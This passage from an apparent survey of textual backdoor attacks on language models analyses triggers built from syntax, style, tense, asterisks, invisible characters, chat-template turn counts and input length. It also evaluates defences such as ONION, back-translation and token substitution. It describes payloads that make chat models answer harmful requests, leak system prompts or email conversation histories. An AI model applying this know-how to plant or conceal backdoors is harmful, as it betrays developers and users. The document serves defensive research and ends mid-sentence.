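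Evidence about the first word comes from an attack that needs no training. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies custom chatbots, which a provider builds by writing instructions for an existing model. The provider can hide a backdoor in those instructions, much as the attacker in *BadTemplate* hides one in a chat template. To use the template from *Hidden Killer*, Zhang and colleagues told the model to give a chosen label to any sentence that starts with a subordinating conjunction, and listed "when", "if" and "as" as examples. They did not describe the template's grammar to the model.

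With this instruction, GPT-3.5 gave the target label to more than 98% of triggered news items, compared with the 25% expected from random labels. Zhang and colleagues still class the attack as syntactic, because a victim would be less likely to notice the triggered text than an inserted word. The result shows that a rule about the first word can pick out nearly all of the triggered sentences, so a classifier could learn to reach the same success rate without representing the order of clauses. It isn't evidence of what a poisoned BERT learns, because GPT-3.5 was given the rule in the prompt.

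### Five templates in one pretrained model

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *SynGhost*, planted five templates in the same model, and their results make it less likely that the paraphraser's wording is the whole explanation. They poisoned BERT at the pretraining stage, before any user had adapted it to a task. First, they rewrote parts of a general text collection into each template and discarded the least fluent results. They then continued the model's training with three objectives:

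- Clean text should keep the internal representation it had in a frozen copy of the original model.
- Sentences with the same template should have similar representations, and sentences with different templates should be far apart.
- Small classifiers attached to layers that encode syntax should be able to tell the templates from one another and poisoned text from clean text.

A victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean data, which divides the space of representations among the labels of the new task. Each cluster of rewritten sentences falls in one label's region. The attacker doesn't choose which label each template will produce, but finds out by querying the finished system with rewritten sentences.

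On 17 classification tasks, the average success rate ranged from 85% to nearly 100%. However, the attacker's target is whichever label a template produces most often, so in a task with two balanced labels even a template with no effect would score about 50%. The backdoor also lowered accuracy on clean inputs compared with an unpoisoned model, from 91.4% to 87.1% on SST-2 and from 84% to 65% on a task that matches questions to passages. Cheng and colleagues report that the second gap shrinks to about 1.2 points when the victim has enough computing power for fuller fine-tuning.

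On long IMDb film reviews, three of the templates led the model to predict a negative label and two led it to predict a positive one. The same kind of paraphraser produced all five sets of sentences, so a general trace of paraphrasing can't explain the different labels, and the model must have learned something specific to each template.

The model could still be relying on the first word of the sentence. The five templates typically open with a list marker, a question word, a preposition, an adverb or a subordinating conjunction, so a model could tell most of the sentences apart with very little grammar. Cheng and colleagues examined which words received the most attention when the backdoored model processed a triggered review. These were the opening "when" and the punctuation, while "bad" and "boring" received little attention. A clean model gave more attention to the emotional words.

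Cheng and colleagues interpret this attention pattern as evidence that syntactic structure determines the label. The pattern is equally consistent with a trigger made of one function word and a comma, and attention is only a rough guide to what causes a prediction. A more direct test would be to replace "when" with a conjunction that did not appear in the poisoned training text.

### A tense that works like a phrase

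Grammar and surface words overlap almost completely when the trigger is a tense. Schram's *Tense-based backdoor attacks on large language models* (2024) used the future perfect continuous, as in "they will have been waiting". Chen and colleagues had already tried this tense in *BadNL*. Active sentences in it normally contain "will have been" and a verb ending in "-ing". A model can react to those three words without any concept of tense, and a defender can find them with an ordinary text search.

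Schram trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to sort short texts into six emotions, and used the trigger to make it answer "joy". These are the success rates on rewritten texts whose correct label was some other emotion:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32.4% |
| 0.1% | 38.0% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% |
| 1% | 100% |

The attack needs little poisoned data, which makes sense for a trigger that is rare and easy to recognise. But the first row shows that a classifier with no backdoor already labelled a third of the rewritten texts as joy, so the backdoor accounts for about 63 of the 95.8 percentage points.

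The attack on a larger model was weaker. Schram fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 to translate English into four languages and to refuse requests for Italian. In some of the Italian training examples, the English sentence was in the trigger tense and the reply was a real translation. Schram tried poisoning rates between 2% and 10% of the whole dataset, and the best success rate was 76.8%. Schram concludes that the idea works on large language models but is not yet practical.

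Llama 2 also did the rewriting, which left some artefacts. One text was the heading of a numbered question, with no verb to change. Llama 2 repeated it and then added a question about the year 2050, with the labels "Input:" and "Output:" from its own instruction format. Schram removed repeated text automatically but did not clean the rewrites by hand. If enough poisoned examples contain such artefacts, a model can use them as the trigger instead of the tense.

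### Biblical film reviews

Style is harder to reduce to a few words. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021), by most of the *Hidden Killer* team, used STRAP, a system that paraphrases a sentence into a neutral style and then into a chosen one. The paper tried the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare, Romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets.

To choose a trigger style, the researchers trained BERT to distinguish original film reviews from rewritten ones, assuming that a style BERT can easily recognise will make a good trigger. BERT recognised biblical rewrites with 94.7% accuracy, and the attack that used them also succeeded 94.7% of the time. For tweet-style rewrites, BERT's accuracy was 78.4% and the attack succeeded 72.3% of the time. This difference makes sense because film reviews are already closer in style to tweets than to the Bible.

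The style backdoor had a success rate between 90% and 98% across three datasets and three small classifiers. Qi and colleagues also trained the model to tell poisoned examples from clean ones, a step that only an attacker who controls training can add. The benefit was small, since the success rate for BERT on film reviews was still 92.2% without it. The style backdoor hurt normal performance more than the inserted triggers did, lowering BERT's accuracy on clean reviews from 91.7% to 88.6%.

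In a reading test like the one in *Hidden Killer*, the scores correspond to annotators catching 4 of 40 biblical reviews and wrongly flagging 9 of the 160 originals. The low detection rate is less surprising given that many of the rewrites barely have a biblical style. In one published example, a "stunning lyrical work" became "a mighty work of the lord". In another, a sentence about well-aimed jabs only dropped "dead-center" and added "precise", with no archaic or religious vocabulary.

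Qi and colleagues do not break down the success rate by how biblical the sentences sound. If the backdoor works as well on the sentence about jabs as on the one about the lord, the model must be using subtler cues. These may be patterns that STRAP introduces when it paraphrases, which a reader would not call a style.

### Changed meanings

The main objection to all of these attacks is that paraphrasing tools can change what a sentence means. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (Hou, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of SCPN doing this. It turned the fragment "over and over again" into "when you get back, it's over", and a remark about someone who wants both things and achieves neither into "as he seems to want, he's in trying and changing".

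The baselines of about a third in Kim and Lee's experiments and in Schram's suggest that such errors can also inflate the success rate. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raises the same concern about style transfer, suggesting that it can change a sentence's correct label.

*Mind the Style of Text!* gives a rough idea of how often paraphrasing loses meaning, although its human judgements come from a different kind of attack, in which Qi and colleagues rewrote film reviews repeatedly until an unpoisoned classifier made a mistake. Annotators found that only 43% of the successful SCPN rewrites and 49.5% of the successful STRAP rewrites kept the original sentiment. This selection favoured bad paraphrases, because a rewrite with the wrong sentiment is more likely to cause a mistake. Ordinary poisoned examples probably keep their sentiment more often, but the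 figures are too low to assume that paraphrasing preserves a label.

Researchers have been slow to change tools. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still represents syntactic attacks with SCPN, an old paraphraser, and the *Hidden Killer* template. A defence may do well in such a test partly because of quirks in SCPN's paraphrases.

### What better paraphrasers can fix

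Hou and colleagues replaced SCPN with a language model fine-tuned to write poisoned examples. It produces much more fluent sentences than SCPN, such as "Were he to aspire for both, he'd find himself achieving neither". They combined the *Hidden Killer* template with the subjunctive mood and reported a success rate of almost 100%, with lower perplexity and fewer grammatical errors than earlier methods.

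A fluent rewrite can still change the meaning. One review said that a film's spirit of abandon makes it unexpectedly giddy to watch. The rewrite begins "If only it had the spirit" and says that the film would then be giddy to watch, which turns praise into a complaint. The trigger itself causes this, since the subjunctive often presents a fact as untrue or imagined. The subjunctive also adds recognisable words. Hou and colleagues list "if", "were", "had", "should" and "suppose" as typical openings, and the main clause usually contains "would".

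*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), which uses language models to write style triggers, points out that perfectly formed sentences may stand out in a dataset where people write carelessly. A more distinctive style may work better as a trigger but also be easier to spot. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) finds a similar trade-off, in which attacks that use language models to change syntax or style are stealthier than other methods but less effective than word triggers.

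An experimenter could also rewrite clean examples in other templates or styles and keep their correct labels, so that the paraphraser's wording doesn't serve as a cue. These examples would act like the near misses that Huang and colleagues used for word combinations. The method would not show whether a model responds to the sentence structure or to the opening word, because any sentence that fits the trigger template still needs a subordinate clause at the start.

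### Syntax and style in recent chat models

Most of these experiments used small classifiers, but Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted backdoors with similar triggers in three chat models to test a method of removing them. Each backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. For each one, they used 200 poisoned examples, 20,000 ordinary instructions and a set of harmful requests with refusals. They then counted how many of 99 harmful requests the model did not refuse.

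| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Question template | Question-template backdoor, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84% | 93% | 78% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 85% | 88% | 75% | 23% |
| Mistral, 7B | 78% | 87% | 55% | 3% |

Style was more effective than the random string in all three models, so a trigger spread across a whole sentence is not necessarily harder for a chat model to learn. The syntactic trigger was the weakest, but it succeeded 96% of the time on Mistral when the payload was instead a fixed insult at the start of the reply. This suggests that the model could recognise the pattern. However, half of the examples in that comparison were poisoned, and this larger share may also explain the difference.

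Iwahana and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so rewriting that damages a request's meaning is a problem here too. If a harmful request is garbled, a confused but harmless reply counts as a success because it contains none of those phrases.

The syntactic trigger in the table is a direct question that opens with a word such as "how", "why" or "where", not the *Hidden Killer* template. Such questions are rare in the SST-2 training data, making up 0.02% of it, but "How do I ...?" is one of the most common ways to begin a chat. A model with this backdoor would answer many harmful questions from people who knew nothing about the trigger, and a safety tester who phrased a few requests as questions would probably find it.

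## Formatting, chat templates and input length as triggers

### Asterisks and set phrases

People often put asterisks around a word in a prompt to stress it, a habit that comes from Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. *SABER* (Jin, Li et al., 2025) used these asterisks as the trigger for an attack on a model that reads a programming task and writes a step-by-step plan, which a second model uses to write the code. In each poisoned example, one word of the task had asterisks around it and the plan contained a reversed comparison, such as "less than" instead of "greater than". A programmer who asked for the largest element of a list and put asterisks around "maximum" then got a plan for finding the smallest. The resulting code still runs, so only a test or a careful review would reveal the error.

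With 6% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked on 17 of 21 test prompts (81%) in one set and 16 of 22 (73%) in another. With 1% poisoned, it worked on three prompts in the first set and one in the second. At the 6% rate, three copies of the nonsense token "bb" worked on one fewer prompt in each set than the asterisks did, so these small tests don't show that either trigger is easier to learn.

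The 6% figure also understates how much of the relevant data was poisoned. Only 754 of the 9,000 training examples suited this payload, and Jin and colleagues poisoned 540 of them, leaving 214 with a correct plan. With so few correct examples, a model might reverse comparisons even without the asterisks. In one published example, the plan stayed correct when the asterisks surrounded "Return", "element" or "assign" instead of "maximum", which suggests that the model had learned to respond to the asterisks and the word together. But Jin and colleagues report no false trigger rate, and they score ordinary plans by their overlap with reference plans, which one swapped word hardly changes.

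Three graduate students looked for poisoned prompts. They flagged the version with asterisks in 2 of 63 judgements (3.2%), the version with one "bb" in 86%, and the version with three in 100%. They saw each prompt in all three versions, so the one with asterisks may have looked like the clean original. The perplexity filter ONION reduced the asterisk trigger's successes from 17 to 13 in the first set and from 16 to 14 in the second. It reduced successes about as much for three copies of "bb", so the asterisks had no clear advantage against the filter.

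Phrases from a prompt's layout can also act as triggers. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compares candidate triggers on Qwen3, an eight-billion-parameter chat model. With layout phrases such as "Answer Choices: (A)", the payload appeared on 94–95% of triggered inputs and 0–18% of the others. Medical phrases such as "presents to the emergency department" were much less selective. The payload appeared on 28–29% of inputs without them, close to the 32% for a model poisoned with no trigger. Layout phrases are probably easier to isolate because they occur at predictable places in formatted prompts and rarely in ordinary prose.

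### Characters that readers cannot see

Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, includes characters with no width on screen. Chen and colleagues used 24 of them as triggers in 2020. The language models of the time could not match a word containing one of these characters to their vocabulary, so they replaced it with a generic token for unknown words. The sentence still looked ordinary to a reader. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) instead swaps letters for look-alikes from other alphabets.

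Recent work on invisible characters mostly studies attacks other than backdoors, but it is relevant to whether an invisible trigger would still work. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests whether five leading models, without any data poisoning, follow instructions written entirely in invisible characters. OpenAI's models were more likely to decode zero-width characters, while Anthropic's were more likely to decode Unicode tags, a separate set of invisible characters. A model that can decode a whole hidden message could presumably learn to react to a single hidden character.

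Invisible characters are easy to remove, however. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, simple cleaning restored 97% of documents with zero-width characters to their exact original form. Look-alike letters were harder to handle. Unicode's full list of confusable characters caught 98% of the substitutions but made four of nine detectors flag more human-written text as AI-written. A hand-picked table of 47 pairs did not have this effect, but it caught only 62%. An invisible trigger is therefore more like "cf" than a comma, because most English text doesn't need it and a defender can delete it without changing a word.

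*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) uses four special "invisible tokens", which a hidden program adds to the model's input. The program counts how many of eight visible trigger words, all ordinary, a user has typed over several requests, and puts one of the tokens in front of the input. As the count rises, the model first gives weak reasoning with a correct answer, then wrong reasoning with a correct answer, and finally a wrong answer. Average success at the final stage was between 92% and 99% on three reasoning datasets. Cleaning the user's text can't remove a token that the system adds afterwards, but anyone who logs the model's actual input would see it.

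### How a chat template reveals the turn

A chat model usually receives the whole conversation again each time it replies. The chat software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as system, user or assistant. A chat template joins these messages into one long string and ends it with the marker that opens the next reply. A tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, which are words, word fragments and symbols that the model processes as numbers.

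The string contains one user message before the model's first reply. By the ninth reply, it contains nine user messages and eight finished replies, each with its markers, so a model can learn to distinguish eight turns from nine.

Like *BadTemplate*, the attack in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) hides an instruction in the template file. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million model files in GGUF, a common format for open models, with no guarantee that their templates were authentic. Those files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a defender to check against trusted versions, though this check would not detect a turn-based backdoor.

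### A backdoor that starts at the ninth reply

In Lu and colleagues' main experiment, the model is trained to produce a fixed sentence, the payload, from the ninth reply onward. The altered training code also rewards normal answers on earlier turns and penalises the model for assigning probability to the payload there. When the researchers trained one model without any of these auxiliary objectives, it produced the payload on every turn that should have been normal.

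The experiments used versions of Llama 2, Qwen3, Mistral and DeepSeek with four to eight billion parameters. On average, the payload appeared in 98.10% of turns from the ninth onward and was absent from 99.96% of earlier turns. On conversations from two other datasets, the averages were 91.73% and 98.95%, so the models had not merely memorised features of the training conversations. The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

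A fixed sentence is easy to notice, so Lu and colleagues also trained the models to shorten every answer to one sentence from the ninth reply on. GPT-4 rated these answers about three points lower on a ten-point scale for three of the models and 1.9 points lower for DeepSeek. The short answers were still relevant, and a user might think the model just performs poorly in long conversations.

Later turns usually come with longer inputs, so the models might have learned length instead of turn number. To separate the two, the researchers varied the length of the earlier messages in conversations with the DeepSeek model:

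| Reply | Average length of input | Payload appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth | 1,842 tokens | 96.90% |
| Ninth | 2,975 tokens | 98.60% |
| Ninth | 3,885 tokens | 97.00% |
| Eighth | 3,842 tokens | 0.16% |

The eighth-turn inputs were twice as long as the shortest ninth-turn inputs, yet they almost never produced the payload. This is strong evidence that the DeepSeek backdoor responds to the turn number. The other three models were not tested this way.

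### Defences against the turn trigger

Lu and colleagues tried seven defences. The table gives the attack success rate after each one.

| Defence | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.04% | 98.64% | 98.29% | 99.43% |
| ONION | 95.47% | 99.82% | 98.01% | 99.49% |
| Translating the prompt and back | 94.83% | 99.61% | 98.98% | 99.15% |
| Fine-tuning | 96.28% | 95.32% | 70.64% | 97.00% |
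| Pruning (removing weights) | 52.37% | not supported | not supported | not supported |
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | 97.89% | 89.21% | 98.57% | 87.21% |
| Generic role labels | 86.18% | 97.98% | 99.95% | 98.61% |
| New template format for 60% of inputs | 39.14% | 39.21% | 39.82% | 46.32% |

ONION and back-translation had almost no effect, because neither alters the number of turns, which triggers the backdoor. Fine-tuning noticeably weakened the backdoor only in Mistral. Pruning nearly halved the attack's success rate on Llama 2 but also lowered the model's MMLU score from 46% to 35%. Replacing the role labels with plain words such as "User" and "Response" had little effect, so the backdoor does not depend on one particular marker.

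The apparent partial success in the last row comes from combining two very different results. The researchers left 40% of the inputs in their original format, and those inputs account for most of the remaining successes. On the rewritten inputs, which had different labels, separators and message boundaries, the average success rate was only 4.6%.

Rewriting every input also brought the success rate below 5%, but it cut the MMLU score by 45.9%. An unpoisoned model lost 47.4%, so the unfamiliar format causes the damage, not the backdoor. A loss of that size takes the average score from about 59% to 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The success rate may therefore be low because the new format hides the turn number, or because it degrades the models so much that they can't reliably produce the payload.

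A simpler defence, which Lu and colleagues did not test, might be to limit the conversation history. If a chat system sent the model only the last few exchanges, the model would never receive nine turns at once. The template could stay in the format the model was trained on, but users would lose the earlier context, and the defence would fail if the attacker had chosen the third reply as the trigger.

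### Input length as a trigger

The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* is the number of tokens in the input. A model can learn this trigger because it has to keep track of word order. Attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, does not by itself distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so models add information about each token's position. Many current models do this by encoding the distances between tokens. The last token is further from the first in a longer input, so the model has information about length without any special word or mark.

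Wen and colleagues used three kinds of condition:

| Variant | The backdoor fires when the input has | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | at least a given number of tokens | conversations that grow by themselves |
| Band | a number of tokens within a given range | avoiding very short and very long inputs |
| Exact | one particular number of tokens | an attacker who writes the triggering input |

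The models were first trained to sort news items into four topics, but to give the attacker's topic when the input met the length condition. Qwen3 and Phi-4 gave the attacker's topic for every triggered input with all three variants. Gemma 3 did so for 96.88% of them with an exact length and 99.49% with a threshold. An unpoisoned model would choose that topic about a quarter of the time.

With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91.43% of the time on average, with a spread of about 8.5 points. The rate approached 100% when 5% of the data was poisoned. The poisoned examples need no unusual wording, because the attacker can pick texts that are already the right length and change their labels.

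As with common words, clean examples that meet the trigger condition weaken the backdoor. Adding 100 of them lowered the attack's success rate to 78% for an exact length, 87% for a band and 95% for a threshold. The exact-length trigger weakened most because all its clean counterexamples had the same length. One of the thresholds was 90 tokens, or roughly 70 English words, so a large collection of real conversations would contain thousands of longer inputs with normal replies, far more than the 100 tested.

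The models learned only an approximate length limit. A second attack made the model reveal its system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives it before the user's first message. The prompts in the test were new to the model, so it had learned to copy whatever instructions it was given. With a threshold of 64 tokens, it revealed the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% at 63 and 100% from 67 on. A tester who tried inputs slightly shorter than the threshold would therefore have a good chance of finding the backdoor. Training on more clean examples near the threshold made the limit sharper but lowered the attack's peak success rate.

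A third attack used the natural growth in a conversation's length as its trigger. The payload was a command to email the conversation history to the attacker. It appeared in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 78% of those above 700. In 75% of the conversations above 700 tokens, the email also contained the right text, although the researchers compared only its first 30 tokens with the history. That group had only 32 conversations, and Wen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

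### What the length trigger responds to

Longer texts might also differ in wording, so Wen and colleagues changed the position information without changing the text. They used news items of 30 to 60 tokens and a Gemma model whose backdoor should fire at 90 tokens. Adding the same number to every position left the target topic at its normal rate of 24.2%. Multiplying every position by two raised the rate to 81.7%, and multiplying by three raised it to 100%.

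The difference between adding and multiplying is that only multiplying moves the tokens apart. For an input of *T* tokens with positions multiplied by *k*, the distance from the first token to the last is

$$
d = k\,(T-1)
$$

The first and last tokens of a 40-token item are normally 39 positions apart. With *k* = 3 they are 117 apart, farther than in an ordinary 90-token text, and the model treats the short item as a long one. The wording did not change, so it can't explain this. But the published rates cover only the backdoored model, so they don't show how often stretched positions would push an unpoisoned model towards the same topic.

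In another test, the researchers added 50 filler tokens to a 50-token item and set the model's attention to ignore them. The rate of outputs on the target topic stayed at 26.7%, whereas real 100-token items always produced that topic. The trigger is therefore the distance between the tokens the model uses, not the size of the input in memory.

They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to test whether the activations encoded input length. In the unpoisoned model, the classifier separated short from long inputs perfectly in early layers but less well in late ones. In the backdoored model, it stayed perfect up to the last layer. The unpoisoned model loses some length information after it identifies the topic, while the backdoored model retains it because its answer depends on length.

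### Defences against the length trigger

ONION had no suspicious word to delete. Its most aggressive setting lowered the success rate from 100% to 90.5%, but only because it shortened the average input from 100 tokens to 90 and moved some texts below the length threshold. BAIT, which searches a model for outputs that a backdoor may be forcing, flagged none of the backdoored models and found either nothing or a string unrelated to the payload.

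STRIP, an older defence, mixes an input with random clean texts and checks whether the model's answers still vary. A triggered input should keep producing the same answer. Each added text was about 60 tokens long, so the defence pushed some harmless inputs over the threshold. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the variation in the backdoored model's answers fell almost to zero, compared with 0.79 on the same scale for a clean model. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the two models showed similar variation. STRIP can thus expose this backdoor by accident if the tester starts from texts of a suitable length. If the trigger is an exact length or a band of lengths, however, the added text might overshoot it.

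Fine-tuning was a better defense than the filters, but the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after the researchers trained the prompt-revealing model on an unrelated news task. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so the owner would be unlikely to notice the backdoor from its accuracy.

A defender who suspects a length trigger can write the same request at several lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. This takes much less work than searching for an unknown word, since length is a single number. Wen and colleagues don't claim that the backdoor is undetectable, but they also built a trigger that combines length with a word such as "cf", which would escape this test unless the defender guessed the word too.

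### How much access each attack needs

*MetaBackdoor* assumes the least access of these attacks, because the attacker only contributes training examples. The attacker still has to estimate how the victim's software will count tokens, though the estimate can be slightly off if the trigger is a threshold rather than an exact length. The system prompt is a bigger problem because, by the paper's default definition, the length covers the whole formatted input. A company that adds 500 tokens of instructions to every request could set off a 90-token threshold from the first message, and would then discover the backdoor immediately. The email attack also needs a system that sends messages without asking the user first.

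Anyone can train and upload a model, as the attacker in *SABER* does, but the attack then depends on programmers downloading it and putting asterisks around the right words. The victim could still catch the reversed comparison in code review or testing.

Lu and colleagues assume that an attacker can change a company's training code, which is harder than contributing data. The altered code can insert a payload at the ninth turn only if the company's training data contains conversations that long. The dataset in their experiments consisted mainly of short conversations, and they joined pieces together to make longer ones, which an attacker who leaves the stored data untouched can't do. If most of a company's training conversations end after three or four turns, the attacker has to choose an earlier turn, where an ordinary test is more likely to reach the backdoor.

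The attack by Imu and colleagues requires the most access, since the attacker must control both the model's training and the software that prepares its input after deployment. Someone with that much access could add hidden instructions to the input of an unmodified model and would hardly need a backdoor in its weights.

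## Filters that inspect the text

Filters are among the easiest backdoor defences to apply because they work on the text and leave the model's weights alone. A developer can filter the training data before training, or each request before the model processes it. Either way, the filter's designer has to guess what a trigger looks like, and most early designers expected an inserted word.

### Deleting one word at a time

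ONION, the filter that researchers have tried most often on structural triggers, works on incoming text. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, started from the observation that an inserted trigger makes a sentence less fluent. Their filter first uses GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of the whole sentence, *p*<sub>0</sub>. It then deletes the first word, calculates the perplexity again, puts the word back and moves on to the next one. The suspicion score of word *i* is the fall in perplexity when that word is missing:

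$$
f_i = p_0 - p_i
$$

The filter removes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the model. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy on clean text. This table applies the procedure to two versions of a sentence, using invented perplexities.

| Text | Deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
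| The soup was cf cold, the bread was stale. | cf | 400 | 60 | 340 |
| The soup was cf cold, the bread was stale. | soup | 400 | 430 | −30 |
| The soup was cold; the bread was stale. | ; | 65 | 110 | −45 |
| The soup was cold; the bread was stale. | soup | 65 | 75 | −10 |

ONION assumes that a sentence reads better without its trigger. This is true of an inserted trigger such as "cf", but not of a trigger that replaces something the sentence needs. For example, deleting a semicolon that replaced a comma can make the sentence less fluent. Even an odd punctuation mark can get a low suspicion score, because the sentence may be just as odd with nothing in its place.

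ONION sometimes deletes punctuation. It removed a comma with a score of only 2.42 from one clean film review, so a low threshold might break some punctuation triggers by accident. Higher thresholds don't cleanly separate triggers from ordinary words. In the published examples, the inserted trigger "mb" scored 86.88, while the word "soccer" in a clean review scored 86.90.

### What ONION stops

On film reviews, ONION removed the inserted rare word from about 76% of triggered inputs to BERT. The backdoor worked every time the word remained and 18% of the time after ONION removed it. The word's frequency made little difference. ONION lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 40% for rare words, from almost 100% to 33% for medium-frequency words, and from 93% to 39% for common words. It lowered accuracy on clean inputs by less than two percentage points.

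In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues ran the same filter against three kinds of trigger. These are BERT's attack success rates before and after filtering:

| Trigger | Film reviews | Offensive language | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% → 40.3% | 100% → 52.7% | 100% → 52.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% → 81.3% | 100% → 58.7% | 100% → 36.6% |
| Sentence pattern | 98.2% → 98.0% | 99.2% → 98.9% | 99.9% → 97.7% |

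Filtering had almost no effect on the sentence-pattern trigger, as expected, since that trigger contains no out-of-place word. The fixed sentence used as a trigger in the film reviews, "I watched this movie", is fluent, so deleting one of its words may well make the text less fluent.

There is less evidence about style triggers. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes triggers in the style of the Bible or poetry as strongly resistant to ONION, which makes sense if no single word carries the style. But part of this resistance may come from the rewriting, because removing a trigger can't prevent errors that rewriting causes by itself. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* left a hate-speech dataset out of its defence tests because the style backdoor's effect there was only about 1%.

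Long texts are another difficulty for ONION. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not stop inserted triggers in IMDb reviews, probably because one word hardly changes the perplexity of a long review. *BFClass* found that ONION had a large effect on the same dataset, so the outcome must depend on the attack and the filter's settings. ONION also gets slower as texts get longer, because it runs GPT-2 once for every word.

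### Rewriting the input

A defender can also rewrite the whole text to try to remove the trigger without finding it first. Back-translation translates the text into another language and back, which should keep the meaning but change the wording, clause order and punctuation. This should work especially well against punctuation triggers, because a translation system is unlikely to reproduce a misplaced exclamation mark. However, back-translation has not been tested against PuncAttack.

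Back-translation worked less well against syntactic triggers. When Qi and colleagues translated film reviews into Chinese and back, the attack success rate on BERT fell to 50% for rare words and 54% for the fixed sentence, but only from 98% to 92% for the sentence pattern, which opens with a "when" clause. Using Chinese may have helped the attacker, because Chinese usually puts such clauses first. The translation therefore tends to preserve the trigger, and might even create it by moving a "when" clause to the front of a clean sentence.

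Rewriting with the most common template worked better than back-translation, cutting the attack's success rate to 62%, but the defender must already suspect a syntactic trigger. Back-translation also lowered an unpoisoned BERT's accuracy on clean text from 92% to 85%, and the common template lowered it further. Qi and colleagues consider this too large a loss for practical use. Hou and colleagues later wrote that the two methods achieved "ideal results", which overstates how well they worked.

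*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) compares the costs of ONION and back-translation on film reviews, using a rare phrase as the trigger:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 100% |
| ONION | 56.2% | 29.3% |
| Back-translation of inputs | 85.8% | 42.2% |
| Back-translation of training data | 87.4% | 35.2% |

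ONION stopped the most attacks but left the classifier only slightly more accurate than random guessing. In its original tests, it lowered accuracy by less than two points, so the threshold here was probably much more aggressive. Rewriting the training data stopped more attacks and preserved more accuracy than rewriting the inputs, perhaps because it removes many of the triggers before the model can learn them.

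Filters that rewrite the input would be harder to accept in a chat system than in a topic classifier, which can work from a loose paraphrase. If a user asks a chat model to correct the punctuation of a paragraph, the model needs the original text.

### Changing the meaning and keeping the form

*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that preserves whatever might be a trigger. The filter relies on a triggered sentence keeping the attacker's label whatever its other words mean.

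The filter keeps function words, punctuation and rare words. It replaces the other words with common ones that have the same part of speech and that the classifier strongly associates with a different label. It does this ten times, choosing the replacements at random each time. If the classifier still gives the original label with a probability above 90% in at least nine attempts, the filter flags the sentence.

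In one example, a backdoored classifier labeled "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain" positive. The label stayed positive after word substitution changed the sentence to "when you're in anger by void, his rumor sucks in pain". Substituting words in a clean sentence about "a loving little film" changed its label to negative, so the filter let that sentence through.

Li and colleagues tested the filter on five syntactic triggers. The table shows the share of triggered texts that each method detected with BERT, averaged over the five triggers.

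| Data | Token substitution | Common template | ONION | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.8% | 42.2% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| News topics | 95.7% | 48.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| DBpedia entries | 97.5% | 40.3% | 8.0% | 5.9% |

This is by far the best of these results for a filter against syntactic triggers. Li and colleagues write that the filter detected 100% of poisoned sentences, but with this model it did so only when the triggers were inserted words or sentences. They also identified the trigger correctly in every test by parsing the flagged sentences and picking the most frequent template.

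False alarms are a bigger problem than the averages suggest, because half of the test texts contained a trigger, far more than a deployed system would see. On film reviews, about 90% of the flagged texts contained a trigger, which works out to roughly 10 false alarms per 100 clean reviews. If only one review in a thousand contained the trigger, the filter would flag about 10 triggered reviews and 1,040 clean ones in every 10,000. A company could still use the flags to investigate a suspect model, but it could hardly reject every flagged input.

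The method suits triggers made of function words or punctuation because it leaves these in place. If the trigger were a common noun such as "film", the filter would probably replace it, the label would change, and the sentence would look clean. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when the trigger is in words that carry meaning. It also needs a fixed set of labels, whereas an open-ended chat reply has no opposite label to guide the substitution.

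### Counting features in the training data

A developer with the training data can search it for the association the attacker wants the model to learn. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) finds and removes suspicious examples using the kind of *z*-score that *BITE* uses to choose its trigger words. It calculates scores for single words and for features of each sentence's grammatical tree.

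Counting grammatical features makes the *Hidden Killer* attack very conspicuous. The attacker rewrites 20% of the 6,920 film reviews, or 1,384, and labels them all positive. If half of the other reviews are positive, the positive share of the whole dataset is 60%, while for the trigger template it is practically 100%:

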